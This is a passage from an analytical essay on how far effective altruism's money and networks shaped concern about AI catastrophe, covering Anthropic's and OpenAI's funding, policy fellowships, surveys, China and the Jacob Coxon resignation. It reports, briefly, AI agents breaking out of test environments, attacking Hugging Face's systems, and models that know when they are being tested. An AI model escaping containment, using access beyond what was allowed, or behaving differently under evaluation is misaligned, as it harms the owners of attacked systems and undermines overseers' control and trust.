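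In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give research on controlling superintelligence a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and some effective altruists took this as proof that the grant had worked. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research the following May.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she was one of four directors who dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Another of the four, Tasha McCauley, had been on the board of a British charity that housed several EA projects. Nearly all OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

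Many people read the episode as an EA coup. Toner later said that the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, a reason a director of any philosophy might have. The other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no close tie to the movement. Whatever the motive, the directors' formal power over OpenAI proved much weaker than the combined power of its staff and investor Microsoft.

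### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They have denied belonging to the EA movement, and those denials may be sincere, but they leave out significant ties to it. Dario is a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and an AFP article carried by eNCA describes him as a key figure in EA's early days. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic.

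Donors who had given money to prevent an AI catastrophe supplied or led much of Anthropic's early funding, probably because they hoped that a careful company would do better than a careless one. Tallinn led the first big round, of $124 million, in May 2021, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Moskovitz invested in the same round, as did a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants for AI safety. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in 2022.

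Anthropic also set up a trust with the power to choose most of its directors. The first trustees, named in 2023, included Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a former managing director of GiveWell.

But calling Anthropic an EA company goes too far. Amazon and Google later invested billions, far more than the first two rounds raised, and most of its customers and many of its employees have no connection to the movement. Its founders were already experienced AI researchers when they started it. The evidence shows that people from EA's social and financial circle were unusually important in getting the company started, which is less than the White House memo alleged but more than the founders' denials suggest.

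Money has now begun to flow back from AI fortunes to philanthropy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects these fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, the equivalent of four or five more Gates Foundations. Only part of that money would go to AI safety. Anthropic had completed its listing by late November, and its employees are among the most likely donors.

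Non-profits that are supposed to watch the AI companies may therefore come to depend on those companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies lost 80% of their value. There are also conflicts of interest. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, but objects that no rule requires it to disclose such ties.

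Some of the same money has paid for unwelcome scrutiny. One of Coefficient Giving's grantees, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

### Policy fellows in Washington and London

Open Philanthropy took its model for policy work from the end of the Cold War. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes how the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country fell apart. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on them. Later in 1991 Congress passed the senators' bill to help secure the weapons. The lesson for a donor was that experts who have a plan ready when politicians suddenly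 need one can achieve a great deal for little money.

Fellowships put such experts inside government in advance. A donor pays a specialist's salary for a year or more, and the specialist works for a congressional office or agency that could not otherwise afford one. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards far-off catastrophes and towards licensing rules that suited the biggest companies. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funder and did not choose fellows for their opinions.

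The fellows' employers could ignore their advice, and Congress had passed no licensing law for AI by the time the Trump administration took office, so the programme clearly did not control AI policy in Washington. A fellow's influence is harder to see, because it lies in which experts a senator meets and what she asks them. Two months after its first report, *Politico* found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association.

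The Centre for the Governance of AI in London offers three-month fellowships to people who want careers in AI policy. It grew out of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders. People also move from government to the movement's grantees. Irving, for example, was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute before he led Resolution.

Donors have recently started paying to reach the public too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement was funding coverage of AI. The AI industry was spending more openly on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A year later the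 fund reported no new donations for the quarter, while campaign funds on the safety side had become a major force, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Few of the movement's allies hold posts in the present administration, but the administration has taken up the risks of AI anyway. That same month a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on those risks, including whether people can control the models. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents.

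## Would the concern exist without effective altruism?

Effective altruists are supposed to ask of every grant, "Would it happen anyway without our money?" (Olvera, 2026, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*). The same question can be asked about the worry over AI, but the answer differs for each part of it. The idea that AI could cause extinction would almost certainly exist without the movement. Many senior researchers would probably still hold it, though perhaps fewer of them, and later. A research field of today's size probably would not exist. Governments would probably have done something by now, but less, and with less attention to extinction.

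These answers assume a world in which Toby Ord and William MacAskill never started their charities, Holden Karnofsky stayed in finance, and Dustin Moskovitz gave his fortune to ordinary causes. Nick Bostrom still had his institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky his blog, and Jaan Tallinn his money from Skype. A critic who counts rationalists and transhumanists as part of EA would have to remove them too, and much more of the concern would then disappear.

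### The idea

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe would almost certainly exist without effective altruism, because its main steps were in print before the movement took shape. Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Steve Omohundro had published them by 2008, and Bostrom had published his thought experiment about a paperclip-making machine by 2003. He would probably have written *Superintelligence* anyway, since James Martin provided the money that started his institute.

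By 2014, people could come across the concern about AI catastrophe in a best-selling book, in the field's standard textbook or at the cinema, and none of those depended on EA. This exposure matters because a published idea can still go unread, as the later neglect of Wiener shows.

### The researchers

The best argument that EA was necessary is how long AI researchers neglected the concern before EA existed. Wiener published his warning in 1960, and for forty years nobody in AI built a research programme on it. In 2009 the AI association's panel was still sceptical. EA developed over the following years, and by 2023 both of the panel's chairs had signed a statement about extinction.

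In the version of an AFP report that eNCA carried in November 2026, Nadav Brandes, a scientist interviewed at an EA conference in New York, said that without "those pioneers" of AI safety, nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Brandes studies genetics, not AI, and people at an EA conference are unlikely to think EA made no difference. However, he had once disagreed, and had found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting". The pioneers he had in mind may also have included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who started before EA did.

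AI changed in the same years, which is a larger problem for the argument. In 2009 computers could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, and researchers had little reason to spend their careers on what would happen once computers became smarter than people. Deep learning took off in 2012, just as EA was getting its name. Either development could explain why more researchers began to worry.

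Surveys help to separate the concern from effective altruism. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most cited authors in AI what human-level machines would mean for humanity in the long run. The 29 who replied put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 8% on average. That was before *Superintelligence* came out and before EA's main fund had made any large grant for AI safety. The sample is tiny, and Bostrom was one of the people who most wanted the subject taken seriously. But in the middle of 2016 a far larger group of machine-learning authors gave a median of 5%, and they finished answering before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre.

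By 2023 the fund had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, but the median answer was still 5%. If the money had been changing many researchers' minds, the median should have moved. A small shift could have gone unnoticed, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers.

The surveys are better evidence that researchers' concern arose without EA's money than that it arose without the older circle around Bostrom. By 2016 respondents could have read Bostrom's book, signed the 2015 open letter or seen Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warning about AI in the news.

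Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds after seeing what language models could do, and EA had little to do with that. But Open Philanthropy's $30 million helped fund OpenAI in its early years, so EA may have brought forward the models that alarmed them. The effect was probably small, because Google researchers had published the underlying design in 2017, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and several companies were doing similar work.

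Without EA, Hinton would still have met Bostrom in London in 2015, and Bengio would still have had David Krueger in his laboratory. The Russell book that Bengio read might have been slightly different, because Russell's centre depended on EA grants while he was finishing it, although he had settled on its main idea earlier. Some researchers who thought safety people sounded like missionaries might even have been persuaded sooner if they had heard the same argument from someone outside a movement.

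### China

If worry about AI catastrophe depended on EA, it should be rare where EA is weak. China has few EA groups and no EA donor comparable to Moskovitz, and its government would be unlikely to welcome a foreign movement that tried to steer its AI industry.

Prominent Chinese scientists share the concern anyway. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning professor at Nanjing University, argued in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that serious researchers should not try to build "strong" AI, meaning machines with minds of their own. He saw no reason to expect such a machine to serve human interests. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median answer to the direct questions about extinction was higher among respondents who took their first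 degree in Asia than among Westerners.

Some of this concern came through channels that EA helped to build. In October 2023 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and Russell at Ditchley Park in England. FAR AI, a Californian non-profit that Open Philanthropy funds, helped to organise it. At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Concordia AI in Beijing is also linked to EA. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

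So a Chinese signature on a statement from one of these meetings is poor evidence of independence. Zhou's article is better evidence, because he wrote it five years before the first meeting. But Bostrom's book had been out in Chinese since 2015, and Zhou could have read the argument there.

The Chinese government has also adopted some of the language. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety that listed, among future risks, AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The list closely resembles Omohundro's. Its drafters had probably read some Western work, and a government that values control has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. But the committee was under no pressure from EA's donors. China is good evidence that the worry can take hold without an EA movement around it, but much weaker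 evidence that it would have arisen there without Bostrom and his predecessors.

### The research field

The long silence after Wiener is a much better argument here. His warning was available for decades without producing the laboratories, jobs and students that EA later paid for.

EA-linked funds supplied about 70% of the field's money in 2022 and 2023. Without them, the field would have had about 65% of its actual budget if other donors had replaced half of the lost money, and about 37% if they had replaced a tenth. Other donors would probably have replaced some of it, since Musk and Vitalik Buterin made large gifts that did not come through EA funds.

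Later funding can't replace early funding, though, because it takes about five years to train a doctoral student and longer to train someone who can supervise others. When governments and companies looked for safety researchers in 2023, they found a few hundred people, many of whom EA had trained or supported. Without EA, they would have been just as worried but would have had far fewer people to hire.

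Companies would have done some of the safety work for commercial reasons. The usual way to make a chatbot helpful is to have people compare pairs of its answers, train a second model to predict which they prefer, and train the chatbot to score well with that model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, published an influential version of this method in 2017, partly as safety research. But Brad Knox and Peter Stone had trained programs on human feedback in 2008, and any company with a rude or useless chatbot would have had a reason to develop the method. Companies would have had much less reason to study whether a model's good behavior in tests conceals a problem, since that research costs money and may produce bad news.

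The field depends on EA less than it used to. Olvera, who has worked on AI policy, says that AI safety has built its own routes for recruiting people and is becoming a separate movement. Many newcomers join because they care about AI, and some would rather not be called "AI safety". Coefficient Giving still funds several of those recruiting routes, so Olvera may be describing a change of identity more than a change of funding. Even so, a good part of the field would survive if EA disappeared now, but it would be much smaller today if EA had never existed.

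### Governments and voters

Government action is the hardest of the four to judge, because officials seldom say whose advice influenced them. In 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. That autumn President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their largest models. *Politico* found that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped shape the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

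Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, credited people like these with most of the concrete progress on the worst risks, describing them as "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI and the controls on exports of advanced chips. He added that earlier writing on AI risk had influenced many of those involved. His employer funded some of them, so he had reason to think well of their work, but critics of EA would agree with nearly all of his account.

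Export controls are a doubtful example, however. The United States had strong military and commercial reasons to keep advanced chips from China, and would probably have restricted them even if nobody in Washington had heard of AI alignment. Officials can also pick up fears about AI from films. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about.

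The events of 2026 suggest that legislators respond more readily to incidents than to arguments. Hinton's warnings made headlines when he left Google in May 2023, but according to Fortune (2026), talk of extinction stayed largely out of the US Senate for years afterwards. Jacob Coxon, who was almost unknown and hardly a more persuasive scientist than Hinton, drew a response from Senator Bernie Sanders within a day. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The administration, which had vowed that America would never be "an effective altruist country", has since commissioned its own report on whether people can control the models.

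Many Americans were already worried about AI in 2015, when EA had spent almost nothing on it. In a Monmouth University poll that year, 44% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence. By January 2023, before GPT-4 and the famous resignations, the figure was 55%. The *Politico* poll that Forlini cites found 63%, but it asked a different question, so the last rise may not mean much.

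Films probably explain part of that, and newspapers had been quoting Hawking and Musk. More recently, EA donors have paid for journalism and campaigning, which could have raised the later figures but can't explain the 2015 one. The 2015 figure measures unease rather than urgency. People can tell a pollster that they fear killer machines and still vote entirely on other issues, such as petrol prices. Turning that unease into bills takes people who know how to draft them, and EA's allies had those people ready.

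### Was the worry manufactured?

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres make the most ambitious version of this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an optimistic, often libertarian group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians work to bring about the Singularity, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.

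Gebru and Torres ask why companies spend billions trying to build AGI when nobody can say exactly what it is for or how to test whether it is safe, which would normally make engineers reluctant to build it. They answer that AGI's founders and funders drew on these seven ideologies, which share members, values and a vision of a perfected posthuman future. They trace that vision to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the same people promise utopia and warn of extinction, and that both messages distract from the harm that AI companies do to workers, artists and minorities. They want engineers to build systems that have narrow purposes and that others can test.

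The thesis gets much of the history right. Transhumanists started the organised effort that EA later funded, and they helped DeepMind find its first investor. But the thesis is wrong about why scientists worry. Wiener wrote his warning before most of the seven ideologies had names, Hinton has no known tie to any of them, and eugenics has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

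The label also covers people with opposite expectations about superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil expects it to bring a wonderful future and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone, so we can't tell much from the label about whether someone is worried. And if Gebru and Torres are right about the other six movements, EA was replaceable, because most of those movements are older than EA and their members had been promoting the subject for years.

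Torres has recently focused on EA itself. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and the movement a cult. Torres's evidence includes Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and the $18.5 million that an EA charity spent on a grand house near Oxford while its leaders talked about modest living. These are fair reasons to distrust the movement's leaders about money, but they don't show that anyone persuaded Hinton to worry about AI catastrophe.

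Wang's charge of premeditation, made in the conservative student newspaper the *Stanford Review*, is narrower and easier to test. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents on 21 July. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and on 28 July 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support.

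Some of Wang's links between these groups and EA are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, an EA organisation. Other links are weak. Wang notes that Hedley has an account on the EA Forum, but anyone can open one. He ties Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to EA through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, he calls an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for "progress studies", a more optimistic movement, and once asked on the EA Forum what the two movements disagreed about. Adler had also spent about four years at OpenAI, which is a likelier source of his opinions about AI companies. By Wang's standard, even Torres is tied to EA, through colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2019.

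Wang also points out that Anthropic was among the leading sources of Lieu's campaign money in 2025 and 2026. But Lieu, who has a computer science degree, had already signed the statement on extinction in 2023.

People with EA ties helped organise the response, and some had surely prepared for such an incident, since much of EA's policy spending was meant for that. This isn't enough to show that EA manufactured the concern. EA did not make OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and Wang's links don't explain why 1,300 people would ask the government to slow down an industry that pays them so well.

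### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation became the best-known case in this argument because people could read it in two opposite ways. Most of the public heard the version reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet.

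A week later, Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped to popularise the term AGI, offered the other version in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had formed his views before he entered the industry. In 2021, before he worked on large models, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities. The money came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

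The scholarship matters most because, if the record is right, it gave Coxon an EA tie before he joined OpenAI in 2023. He probably had an interest in longtermism too, since people who win such awards usually do. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", since the records of who received what no longer seem to be public. A grant is also the weakest kind of tie. It doesn't show that Coxon considered himself an effective altruist, let alone that anyone sent him to OpenAI.

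Coxon did plan his exit. Gizmodo reports that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, which is ordinary publicity but doesn't look like a sudden outburst. A few days before Goertzel's article, he answered the "doomer" label in *Time* by telling people to "look at the public statements of the CEOs". That is a good reply to anyone who thinks his opinion is eccentric, but it doesn't address Goertzel's point that Coxon may have held the opinion before he saw any of the evidence.

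The shares Coxon gave up are a better defence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He kept a stake in the industry because he still owned part of OpenAI. But someone following Goertzel's playbook could have waited until November and given the Anthropic shares to charity. Or perhaps Coxon saw that people would listen more closely to someone who had given up his shares.

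The two versions don't really conflict. Coxon may have arrived worried and become more worried. He told Axios that he works with models that "know when they're being tested", and his scholarship could not have taught him that. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the race would make companies do later. Because he was giving his judgement about the future and had no misconduct to reveal, his earlier beliefs are more relevant than they would be if he had left with documents as evidence.

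Hubinger's agreement doesn't fully solve the problem, because he had worked at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and so he too was worried before he joined Anthropic.

Goertzel was once director of research at the same institute, but he came to disagree with its view of the danger and wrote in 2010 that he didn't accept its "Scary Idea". He leads a company that wants to build AGI, and his *A Cosmist Manifesto* is one reason for the C in TESCREAL. This background doesn't make his facts about Coxon false.

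### Where an idea comes from, and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, it would do so no matter who first pointed this out. Anyone can check each step of his argument for mistakes.

Most of us rely on experts, so it matters how they became experts. We learn less from a doctor's recommendation of a drug if the manufacturer pays her, even though the drug may work well.

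Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert with no stake in the matter then issues a warning. Suppose such an expert would issue one with probability 0.4 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were not. The warning is twice as likely if the danger is serious, so the listener should double the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

Now suppose a donor pays people to study the danger and mostly picks people who already fear it. They issue more warnings whether or not the danger is serious, say with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is now only 1.2, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious from 10% to about 12%. All these numbers are invented.

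| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Listener's estimate after one warning | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 18% | 78% |
| Expert whom the donor chose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% | 22% |

The last column assumes that the five experts formed their opinions independently. Real experts read one another and sign the same letters, so five warnings are weaker evidence than either row suggests.

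Everyone in the second row could be sincere, since the donor may have given careers to people who believe what they say but would otherwise have done something else. Some may exaggerate, though. Olvera, who is sympathetic to AI safety, suspects that many of those who publicly put the chance of human extinction above 50% privately think it is lower and "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, their warnings should get an even smaller ratio.

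Funding is a reason to discount an opinion only if the money could have affected it. Russell and Legg had publicly stated their concern before EA had paid either of them anything, so later grants don't weaken those earlier statements. The same test applies to sceptics. A researcher who sells AI products would probably call them safe whether or not they were, so his reassurance is also weak evidence.

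A warning should count for more when the person giving it loses something by speaking. Suppose an employee would give a warning with probability 0.2 if the danger is serious and only 0.05 if it is not. The warning is then four times as likely when the danger is serious, so hearing it should raise a listener's estimate of serious danger from 10% to about 31%. That is why the argument over Coxon's shares matters, and why Hinton's departure from Google impressed people.

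Listeners who can't decide how far to trust these people can look at other evidence. OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers, although it had good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Sceptics suspect that AI companies like to make their products sound all-powerful, as Huamani notes, but that suspicion is harder to apply to Hugging Face, which was the target of the attack and also disclosed it.
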